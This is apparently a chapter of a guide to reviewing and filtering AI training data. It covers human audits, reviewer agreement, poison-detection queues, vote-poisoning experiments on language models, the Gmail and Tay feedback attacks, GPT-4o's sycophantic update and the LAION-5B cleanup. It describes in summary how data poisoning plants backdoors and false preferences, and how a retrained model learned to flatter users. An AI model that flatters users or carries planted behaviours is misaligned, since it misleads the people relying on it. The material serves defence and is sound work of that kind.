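Reading even a modest amount of a dataset can uncover serious faults. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited five public datasets that other researchers had built automatically, mostly from web crawls. Two of them, OSCAR and mC4 (the multilingual version of C4), contain separate collections of text for each language. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain pairs of sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other.

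The team recruited 51 volunteers who together were proficient in about 70 languages. For each language they audited in a dataset, a volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked each one as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for sentence pairs, wrongly translated. A batch took from two minutes to two hours. The team asked volunteers to forgive small translation mistakes, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality.

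| Dataset | Languages audited | Correct lines, counting every language equally | Correct lines, weighted by each language's size | Languages less than half correct | Languages with no correct lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 | 0 |

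Of the 205 samples, 87 were less than half correct and 15 contained no correct line. Much of the text that mC4 labelled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text it labelled as Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. The team chose mainly the smallest languages, so these figures don't describe the datasets as a whole.

The gap between the two averages helps to explain why few people had reported the problems. A random line from mC4 has a more than 63% chance of coming from one of its eight largest languages, and the text in all eight was nearly perfect. The developers had also tested the datasets mostly on large languages. Someone who read a few hundred random lines would have concluded that mC4's text was good, so a developer should sample each language separately.

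The audit scores also correlated with translation quality. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the scores with the quality of a translation model trained on similar data. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.66 with the amount of data and 0.44 with the share of correct lines. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the number of correct lines, which had a correlation of 0.73 with translation quality.

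Many volunteers judged languages they didn't know, using dictionaries and web searches. The team compared some of their labels with those of proficient speakers. The volunteers matched the speakers on 79% of CCAligned lines when choosing between correct and incorrect. The paper reports average agreement of 66% with six categories, although the ten languages it lists average 54%. Agreement on OSCAR, which has no translations to judge, was 98%.

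Kreutzer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that good labels don't require proficiency in the language. The result supports using non-speakers to spot a dataset that is mostly rubbish, but an error rate of one line in five is too high when a reviewer is deciding which individual records to delete. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend that everyone read a sample of 100 sentences before using or releasing a dataset.

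The team also used the volunteers' labels to test an automatic filter. They ran a language classifier over the CCAligned languages in which less than half the lines were correct, and removed the lines it rejected. The median share of correct lines rose from 14% to 44%, but recall fell by 77.5%, so the filter also discarded much of the good text. The team needed the human labels to detect this loss. For Lingala, about 3,000 of 22,000 sentences were left, probably too few to train a useful model.

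### Two reviewers and a measure of agreement

One reader per line is enough to estimate a dataset's quality. When a decision will delete or restore a particular record, having two people judge the record without seeing each other's answers is safer. Their disagreements also show where the policy is unclear.

The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement when bad records are rare, because two people who nearly always answer "keep" will usually match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

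*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of records on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows an invented example.

| | Second reviewer: remove | Second reviewer: keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
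| First reviewer: remove | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| First reviewer: keep | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 960 of the 1,000 documents, so *p*ₒ is 0.96. Each answers "remove" 3% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.942. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. Despite their 96% overall agreement, the reviewers agree on only 10 of the 50 documents that at least one of them wants to remove.

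A low kappa usually means the policy needs clearer rules or more examples. A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since two people can make the same mistake.

When reviewers disagree, the developer can ask someone with more knowledge, such as a native speaker, a privacy lawyer or a scientist. In the example above, this expert would read 40 documents instead of 1,000. The developer should also send the expert a random sample of the cases on which both reviewers agreed, because mistakes they share would otherwise go unnoticed. An introduction to data filtering by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, suggests asking biosecurity experts to help identify text useful for making biological weapons.

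### Reading a queue of suspected poison

A developer might have people check the documents a poison detector flags for false positives. Suppose a dataset of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the clean documents. The 95% figure is optimistic, since none of the experiments described earlier measured recall on a full pretraining set.

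| | Poisoned documents | All documents | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 250 | 10,000,000 | 0.0025% |
| Queue for reviewers | About 238 | About 100,235 | 0.24% |
| Accepted without review | About 12 | About 9,900,000 | 0.0001% |

Poisoned documents are nearly a hundred times as common in the detector's queue as in the dataset, but reviewers still have to read about 420 clean documents for each poisoned one. At one minute per document, a reviewer would come to a poisoned document every seven hours on average, and the whole queue would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year for one person. Having two people read everything would double the hours.

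The developer could instead delete the whole queue unread, which would lose 1% of the clean documents and leave only about 12 poisoned ones. The only benefit of reviewing the queue is recovering clean documents, and any poisoned document that a reviewer mistakes for clean goes back into the training set. If reviewers recognise half of the poisoned documents in the queue, about 131 in total will reach the model. To keep the total to 100, which was too few to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, reviewers would have to recognise at least 63%.

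For ordinary English web pages, deleting the flagged documents is probably better, with a small sample kept for people to read in case it reveals an attack. Reading all the flagged documents makes more sense when they are hard to replace, such as hospital records or documents in a language with little available text.

A second detector can shorten the queue. If it catches 90% of the poisoned documents in the queue and flags 5% of the clean ones, people have about 5,200 documents left to read, which takes 87 hours. About one in 24 of those documents is poisoned. If the developer accepts the rest of the queue, about 36 poisoned documents get through even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The calculation assumes that the second detector doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, which the developer would need to test.

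### How little a clean sample proves

Accepted data is also hard to review, because a random sample will probably contain no poison even if the dataset does. The limit used earlier to judge a source applies here too, so after *n* clean checks, the share of bad documents could still be about 3 / *n*. At this share, *p*, the probability that all *n* documents are good, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is about 5%.

If reviewers read 3,000 random accepted documents and find nothing wrong, 0.1% of all accepted documents could still be bad. In a set of 10 million, that is 10,000 documents. The table shows how many documents reviewers would need to check to support a lower limit.

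| Limit on bad documents in 10 million | Checks needed, with no bad documents found | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 500 |
| 250 | 120,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 300,000 | 5,000 |

To support a limit of 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to plant a backdoor, reviewers would have to read more than they did for the queue in the last example. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad document they see. If they recognise only a share *s*, they need about 3 / (*p* × *s*) checks, so reviewers who miss half of the poisoned documents would have to read 240,000 documents to support the same limit.

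Reading random pages works much better for finding common faults than for finding poisoned data. If a reviewer checks 300 random pages from a source and finds none that are spam or in the wrong language, that is enough to show that fewer than about 1% of the source's pages have those faults. Against poisoning, a developer gains more by restricting who can add data and by planting test records than by reading random pages.

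### Why readers miss poison

A reviewer can read a poisoned record carefully and still have no reason to reject it. The "gearbox" messages were correctly labelled as spam, the planted comments about cars read like ordinary opinions, and the number lists that carried a preference contained nothing a person could interpret.

Reviewers have a better chance of spotting an attack if a developer groups records that came from one account, share a rare phrase or appeared on old pages in the same week. A reviewer can learn very little from one comment recommending a car, but 40 similar comments from unrelated websites suggest a campaign. Grouping also saves time, since one decision can cover many records. It is weaker against an attacker who varies the wording and spreads the records over many accounts, and it won't reveal a pattern that people can't perceive.

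Long stretches without any poison may also make reviewers less attentive. The developer can measure this by adding known test records to the queue, as when testing a filter. If a reviewer catches 60 out of 100, the estimate for *s* in the formula above is 0.6, give or take about 0.1. The test records have to resemble subtle poison, because obvious ones would make the estimate too high.

### Language models as reviewers

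A language model can read a queue of data for review far faster than people can. But its judgments about which data is poisoned are unreliable, as Draganov and colleagues' tests of covert data showed, so a developer may want people to confirm them. However, people tend to accept a machine's answer if they see it before making their own judgment.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. Five workers read each quote and chose the themes that applied, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted.

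Without suggestions, the workers' majority choices included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. When workers saw the suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotes to 19. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but took 66–79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without suggestions. They may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

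Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score against both sets of human labels. It was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, even though GPT-4's answers were the same. A developer who shows reviewers the filter's decision and then treats their labels as the truth will overestimate the filter's precision and recall in the same way. Agreement between reviewers will also rise because they have all seen the same suggestion, so a high kappa would be misleading.

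The experiment can't show whether the workers' answers got better or worse, because the themes were a matter of judgement and had no independent right answer. The workers were not specialists, and experts may be more willing to overrule a model. Both models tested are also now old, and current ones may deserve more trust. But deciding whether a text is toxic, propagandistic or dangerous also involves judgement, so the result is a good reason to hide the model's verdict from reviewers at first.

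*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes the labelling of multilingual text for facts about the speaker. People labelled more than 10,000 examples and saw the model's answers only after making their own judgements. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model identified several things that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that some food "doesn't look vegetarian", which belonged under the label "vegetarian".

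This order keeps the human judgement independent and uses the model to catch oversights, but a person still has to read every record. A developer with too many records can let the model judge all of them, then have people check a random sample without seeing its answers. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate for faults that people can recognise.

### Disturbing material and dishonest reviewers

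Reviewers may have to look at violence, abuse and sexual material, even in datasets built for harmless purposes. In the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, an average of 5.3% of the lines in each CCAligned language were pornographic, and the share was above 10% in 11 languages. A volunteer who had agreed to check translations could easily come across several such lines in a batch of 100.

A developer can reduce this exposure by matching files against fingerprints of known illegal images, so that nobody needs to open them, and by showing other suspect images at a small size, blurred or in greyscale. Reviewers should know what the work involves before they accept it, be able to skip a record or move to other work without losing pay, and have access to counselling. Having two people check every record doubles the exposure, so it makes sense to save the second check for records where a mistake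 would matter. Material that may be illegal needs a separate procedure agreed with lawyers, because in many countries even storing it for review can be an offence.

A reviewer can also be the attacker, or be bribed by one. They could restore poisoned records, remove good ones or tell outsiders what the filter misses. If 20 reviewers split the earlier queue evenly and only one person reads each record, a single dishonest reviewer would see about 12 of the 238 poisoned documents and could restore all 12.

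Requiring two approvals makes this harder, provided the system assigns records at random. One dishonest reviewer could then restore a poisoned document only if an honest colleague failed to recognise it. Two dishonest reviewers working together would be one of 190 possible pairs, so they could expect to control the decision on only one or two poisoned documents. This protection is weaker against poisoned documents that look normal, because honest reviewers would approve many of them.

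Seeded test records help catch dishonest reviewers as well as careless ones, and a signed log of decisions lets the developer recheck everything a suspected reviewer approved. The right to edit the policy or the classifier's training labels needs stricter control than the right to judge records, because someone who mislabels a few hundred training examples could cause the filter to repeat the mistake across the whole dataset.

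### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates training data for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those built into certain regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

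The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, sets out rules on data governance. Developers must manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, examine it for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and deal with any they find. The data must be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A developer could hardly show this without some human checking, but the article doesn't specify who must examine the data or how many records they must read.

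The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of the finished system. People must be able to monitor it in use, override its output and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but the duty covers people who oversee the system in use, not those who review training data. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

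The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks on the training data "where appropriate", without naming any method. None of the three articles expressly requires people to read training data, so a developer could rely on automatic filters and provenance checks, as long as these meet the general standards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives the earlier date for the Annex III uses as 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but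 developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment did not change the text of Articles 14 and 15, but it gave some developers another way to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A high-risk system counts as meeting them if it also falls under the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products and meets that law's conditions.

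A new European Union rule that bears on data cleansing takes effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. From then, companies may not market AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless reasonable safeguards are in place. The regulation's introductory notes mention data cleansing as one possible safeguard, alongside training a model to refuse and filtering its output.

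## Filtering feedback data and keeping filters up to date

An attacker has only one chance to get past the filter when a developer trains a model once on a fixed web crawl. If a service retrains on its users' reports, the attacker can try again with every retraining and use the result of one attempt to plan the next.

Suppose a campaign of false reports has a 5% chance of getting past a mail service's data filter. If the service retrains its spam filter every week, an attacker who tries every week for a year has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^52). The calculation assumes the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts, but anyone can send a test message after each retraining to see whether the model has changed.

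Feedback also lets an attacker control labels, whereas a comment planted on a web page supplies only text. When someone presses "not spam", they supply the answer the model is trained to give.

### Tay and Gmail

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is unclear how much of Tay's output came from learning. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down within 24 hours, after it posted racist and sexist messages. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, lists the case as poisoning by a coordinated group of users.

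Some of Tay's offensive posts only repeated messages that users had told it to repeat, as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported. A training data filter could not have stopped these posts, which needed a check on Tay's output. The newspaper quotes Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, as admitting "a critical oversight for this specific attack". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay went on from parroting users to producing offensive messages of its own, and that a spokesperson said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Neither Lee's remark nor the spokesperson's shows that Microsoft had retrained Tay on the abusive tweets.

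Gmail provides a clearer example of an attack on training data. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) drew on his anti-abuse work at Google to describe how advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that Gmail's filter would learn to let similar mail through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein didn't say whether any of them worked.

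People also use false feedback to harm legitimate targets. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its ranking. A mail service therefore has to expect false reports meant to harm honest senders as well as those meant to protect spam.

### Poisoned votes on a language model's answers

Language model companies collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses these votes in training. Users can't write the answers they vote on, so their votes might seem only to reinforce what the model already does.

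*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an ordinary user could change a model with votes alone. The simulated attacker phrased questions so that the model would sometimes give a false answer, then voted for the false answers and against the true ones. The researchers fine-tuned Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 of these poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback. They used KTO, a training method that learns from separate up and down votes.

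They then tested the model with multiple-choice questions that offered one true or safe answer and one poisoned one, and with open questions.

| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned answers, multiple choice | Poisoned answers, open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 51–65% | No effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

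Before the attack, the model chose the claim about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. These are large shifts, although picking between two answers at random would score 50%. The effect on open questions matters more, because that is how people use a chatbot, and only the insecure code appeared in those answers. False claims did not appear in open answers until the researchers used 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, and then in only 16% of answers. It seems easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

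The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers, the figures for the animal were about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this effect comparable to the KTO result, but it is much weaker.

Honest data gave little protection, as with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. In the false news test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack. But the experiment used simulated feedback, small models and no abuse controls, and companies may filter votes in ways that would have stopped the attack.

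Earlier studies measured the poison as a share of the data, and their results vary widely. One study tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to predict people's preferences and use its scores as rewards. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), an attacker had to poison at least 5% of the data, which may be too much to be practical. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through direct preference optimisation, and another attack that needed to flip only 0.3% of the preference labels. The studies used different attacks and datasets, so they don't show how much safer one method is than another, but the lower figures are the more cautious basis for a filter.

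### Holding reports back

The first control is to quarantine each report for two weeks before using it for training. This gives a mail service's staff time to find and close fake accounts and discard everything those accounts sent. If staff close 60% of an attacker's accounts in that time, 60% of the false reports never reach the model.

The drawback is that the spam filter is trained on new spam two weeks late. A blocklist can partly make up for this, since staff can add a new spam campaign to it within minutes and remove the entry just as quickly if they were wrong. The delay also makes it harder for an attacker to work out which reports changed the model. Bursztein recommends giving attackers as little feedback as possible, as late as possible.

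Holding reports also lets the service compare them. MITRE describes a 2020 case in which the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many altered copies of one program to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. Some of the copies didn't run, but the platform's users would still see them classified as that ransomware. The copies shared 74% to 98% of their code and had all been compiled at the same moment, a pattern that could only be seen by comparing the files.

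Staff should be careful about whom they blame for fake feedback. Bursztein saw many cases in which attackers promoted innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. If a thousand fake accounts mark a shop's newsletter as "not spam", the service should discard the reports without treating them as evidence against the shop.

### Limits on each account

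The next control limits how many reports the service uses from each account, so that a few accounts can't supply a large part of the training data. Suppose an attacker sends 500 false reports from each of 200 accounts, while honest users send 900,000 reports. The attacker supplies 100,000 of the million reports, or 10%. If the service uses no more than five reports from any account, the attacker can supply at most 1,000.

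| Attacker's accounts | Reports used from each | False reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 (no limit) | 100,000 | 10% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.11% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 100,000 | 10% |

The limit cuts the attacker's share by a factor of 90, but an attacker with 20,000 accounts is back at 10%. Bursztein points out that such limits have helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. MITRE advises services with rate limits on model queries to watch for users who rotate accounts or use stolen passwords. The protection therefore depends on how much a usable account costs. A service can raise that cost by ignoring reports from accounts that are only a few days old or have never received ordinary mail.

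A low overall share of false reports may also be the wrong goal. The attacker in the second row still gets 1,000 false reports into training, ten times the number of poisoned votes that worked in the false news test. Under the same limit, an attacker would need only 20 accounts to cast those 100 votes. The overall share also doesn't show whether the false reports are concentrated on one target. If a small company's newsletter normally receives 20 reports a week, 1,000 false ones would make up 98% of that week's training reports about that sender. The service should therefore also limit how much any group of new reports can change the treatment of one sender, word or subject.

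In the table, no honest user sends more than five reports. In practice, a strict limit would discard useful reports from people who report a lot of spam. Bursztein suggests that a service could instead give each further report from the same account less weight. If the second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 500 reports from one account count as much as about 6.8 full ones.

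### Testing the new model before release

Some false reports will get through, so the service also has to check the retrained model. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release. Its labels have to come from trusted people, not user reports, or the attacker could change the test along with the model. This check works like Reject on Negative Impact, except that it tests a whole retraining at once. Both can miss errors on messages that the test set doesn't contain.

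A service can cover more cases by running the new model alongside the old one on real mail, without letting the new model affect delivery. If the two disagree on 0.3% of 10 million messages, staff have 30,000 disagreements to examine. That rate might be normal after retraining, but if 8,000 of the disagreements involve one sender, someone may have targeted that sender.

Comparing each new version only with the previous one can miss a gradual attack. If the service accepts any change of less than one percentage point, a campaign that lowers recall by half a point a week will pass every time and reduce recall by 26 points in a year. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline within weeks.

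After these tests, the service can release the new model to a small share of users and watch for problems. How well this works depends on what the service measures, as OpenAI found in a case that involved no attacker. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an additional reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

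*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how the fault got through testing. The pre-release tests did not check for flattery. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users in a limited trial liked it. Much like the votes used in training, the trial measured whether people approved of the answers, so it was bound to favour a model that had learned to please. A limited release needs at least one measure that doesn't come from the feedback in the training set.

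### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version of the model. It could do this quickly because it still had a working copy of that version. Every service that retrains its models should keep earlier versions ready for use, decide in advance who may order a rollback, and practise carrying one out.

When poisoned data is the cause, the service has to restore the dataset as well as the model, because false reports left in the dataset will bring the problem back at the next retraining. The dataset has to go back to a point before the attack began, which may be much earlier than the day somebody noticed it. If false reports started four weeks ago and the service retrains weekly, last week's model was already trained on three weeks of them.

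Returning to a four-week-old dataset also loses four weeks of honest reports. If the service knows which accounts sent the false ones, it can remove only those accounts' reports and retrain. If it doesn't, it can run the old model for a while and put the newer reports back in batches as staff check them.

### Why filters get worse with age

A filter's rules and examples date from when they were collected, but the data keeps changing. People discuss new subjects and invent new slang, including new words for things that a blocklist covers under their old names. Clumsy grammar used to be a useful sign of spam, but it is less reliable now that language models can write spam in clean prose. Attackers also drop the methods that fail and repeat the ones that work.

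An outdated filter can remove too much as well as too little. In 2018, someone writing a blocklist of virology terms could reasonably assume that a page containing several of them was scientific. By 2020, local newspapers and school websites were using many of the same terms. O'Brien and colleagues' filter wrongly removed many non-technical pages about the pandemic.

When a filter's recall drops from 95% to 80%, the share of bad records it misses quadruples, from 5% to 20%. If 10,000 bad records arrive each month, 2,000 get through instead of 500.

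The old test set can't reveal this decline, because an unchanged filter will always get the same score on unchanged records. Every few months, reviewers should label a fresh sample of both the accepted and the removed records. The developer can then compare the filter's recall and precision on the new sample with those measured when the filter was new.

A large drop in recall is easy to detect. With 100 newly labelled bad records, the standard error is about 4 percentage points if recall is 80%, so a fall from 95% to 80% would be clear. Confirming a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 1,100 bad records in each of the two samples. Poisoned records are too scarce for this, so seeded test records have to make up the shortfall, and the people who make them should keep inventing new kinds.

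Developers can use signals that take less work than labelling, such as the share of records a filter removes, to decide when to look more closely. If a filter that normally removes 4% of new records suddenly removes 2%, the incoming data may have improved or the filter may be missing more of the bad records. MITRE advises developers to monitor for changes in the training data because such changes can be a sign of tampering. A holiday or an election can also change the data, and developers can determine the cause only by checking labelled records.

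### When to update a filter

Developers can update a filter on a fixed schedule, after an incident, or when measurements show that it has become worse.

| Update | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | Catches slow decline even if nobody has noticed it | Too slow for a new attack, and wasted work if little has changed |
| After an incident | Deals quickly with a known problem | Does nothing about attacks that nobody has discovered |
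| After a measured decline | Puts the work where it is needed | Detects only the faults that the labelled samples contain |

The right update schedule depends on how quickly the filter's recall falls. If recall starts at 95% and falls by one point a month, a filter updated once a year will miss 11% of bad records on average, and one updated every three months will miss 6.5%. Frequent updates are more valuable when recall falls faster, and a developer can only find the rate by measuring it.

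A sensible arrangement is to measure the filter's performance regularly, update the filter whenever recall falls below an agreed limit, and have a separate fast procedure for emergencies. Emergency changes need a second person's approval, because an attacker could submit many false complaints to provoke a hasty change.

MITRE recommends that developers clean training data before training and "recurrently for an active learning model". "Active learning" usually means that a model selects which examples people should label, but MITRE presumably means any model that keeps learning from new data. The advice applies directly to the mail service, because a clean dataset last month is little evidence that this month's reports are clean. MITRE doesn't specify how often to repeat the cleaning or how well it has to work, so developers have to set those targets themselves.

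### Version records and rescanning

To undo a mistake, the developer must know which filter made each decision. For every dataset version, the developer should record the filter's version, its blocklist, its threshold, the written policy and the labels used to train its classifier, along with the models later trained on that dataset. MITRE advises keeping a dataset's source and a complete history of its changes, and the NSA and its partners recommend a signed log in their May 2025 guidance.

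These records of past filter decisions let the developer run a new filter over old data and look only at the decisions that change. If the new filter disagrees with the old one on 50,000 of 10 million examples, people can check a sample of the 50,000. Some will be bad examples that the old filter missed, possibly from an attack that was unknown at the time. Others will be good examples that it wrongly removed, which the developer can restore if they are still in storage. It is therefore worth keeping removed examples separately, except for illegal material and private data that the developer has no right to hold.

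### Training a filter on its own decisions

Training a new filter on the old filter's decisions teaches it the old filter's mistakes. A developer may be tempted to do this because labelling new examples is expensive, using the records the old filter removed as examples of bad data and the ones it accepted as examples of good data. If a million records include 10,000 bad ones and the old filter has 80% recall, the accepted set contains 2,000 bad records labelled "good". Many of these will probably be of the same few kinds that the old filter couldn't recognise, and the new filter will learn to accept those kinds with more confidence.

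If the data filter is trained on labels from the same user reports as the spam filter, an attacker who sends enough false reports weakens both the spam filter and the data filter meant to protect it. Bursztein warns against imposing penalties based directly on feedback, and recommends first checking that the feedback is genuine and combining it with other evidence. The same caution makes sense for a filter's training labels.

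The remedy is to keep collecting labels that depend on neither the filter nor the reports. Trusted reviewers can label a small random sample of all incoming records, including those the filter would remove, and the developer can give these labels more weight than any others. The developer should also test each new filter on these records before using it, and keep the test records out of the filter's training data.

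### The LAION-5B dataset

LAION-5B shows how hard it is to clean a dataset that other people have already copied. LAION, a German non-profit, built it in 2022 as a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. LAION had filtered the list for illegal images before releasing it.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. He compared images with fingerprints of known abuse material, searched for images similar to those already found, and used classifiers. Some of the fingerprints were perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside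 experts had confirmed 1,008. The confirmed instances amount to about one link in 5.8 million, but each image is a harm in itself. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the links to child protection organisations in the US and Canada.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, together with the older LAION-400M, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before they were published, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner.

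The repair took eight months. LAION obtained lists of fingerprints from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, and Thiel.

| Source of the list | Fingerprints | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION gives the total as 2,236 links, fewer than the sum of the three rows, presumably because the lists overlap. It could find these links without opening any of them because it had stored a fingerprint of each image in early 2023. It had stored the fingerprints to prevent poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues warned that the images behind old addresses could change.

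On 30 August 2024, LAION released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly exposing children's private information. One version leaves out another 65 million images that had both a very high score from an unsafe-image classifier and suspicious words in their captions. A stricter version leaves out 176 million.

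Removing 65 million images as a precaution against a few thousand illegal ones means extremely low precision, but the dataset loses only 1.1% of its links. People with old copies can also compare them with the new list and delete whatever is missing from it. Because nearly all the missing links are harmless, the comparison doesn't reveal which ones lead to abuse material.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse material, and many of those links were probably dead. The limit holds for material that its partners already knew about, but not for images that nobody had catalogued by July 2024. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, so the check could miss a resized copy of a known image. The Internet Watch Foundation's first list produced 11 matches, and a broader one a month later produced 18, so the dataset will need checking again as the lists grow.

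LAION had published links to images, and its users had downloaded the images to their own computers, so LAION could not clean those copies. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION pointed out in its withdrawal notice that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of the abuse material. But each holder had to hear about the problem and act on it.

Models trained on the old dataset remained as well. Deleting an image from a dataset does not undo its effect on the parameters of a model already trained on it. The reliable way to remove that effect is to train a new model on the cleaned data, which is expensive. According to the news site Global Village Space, the Stanford report suggested that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B, and Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 down from the model-sharing site Hugging Face around the time of the re-release.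 Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.
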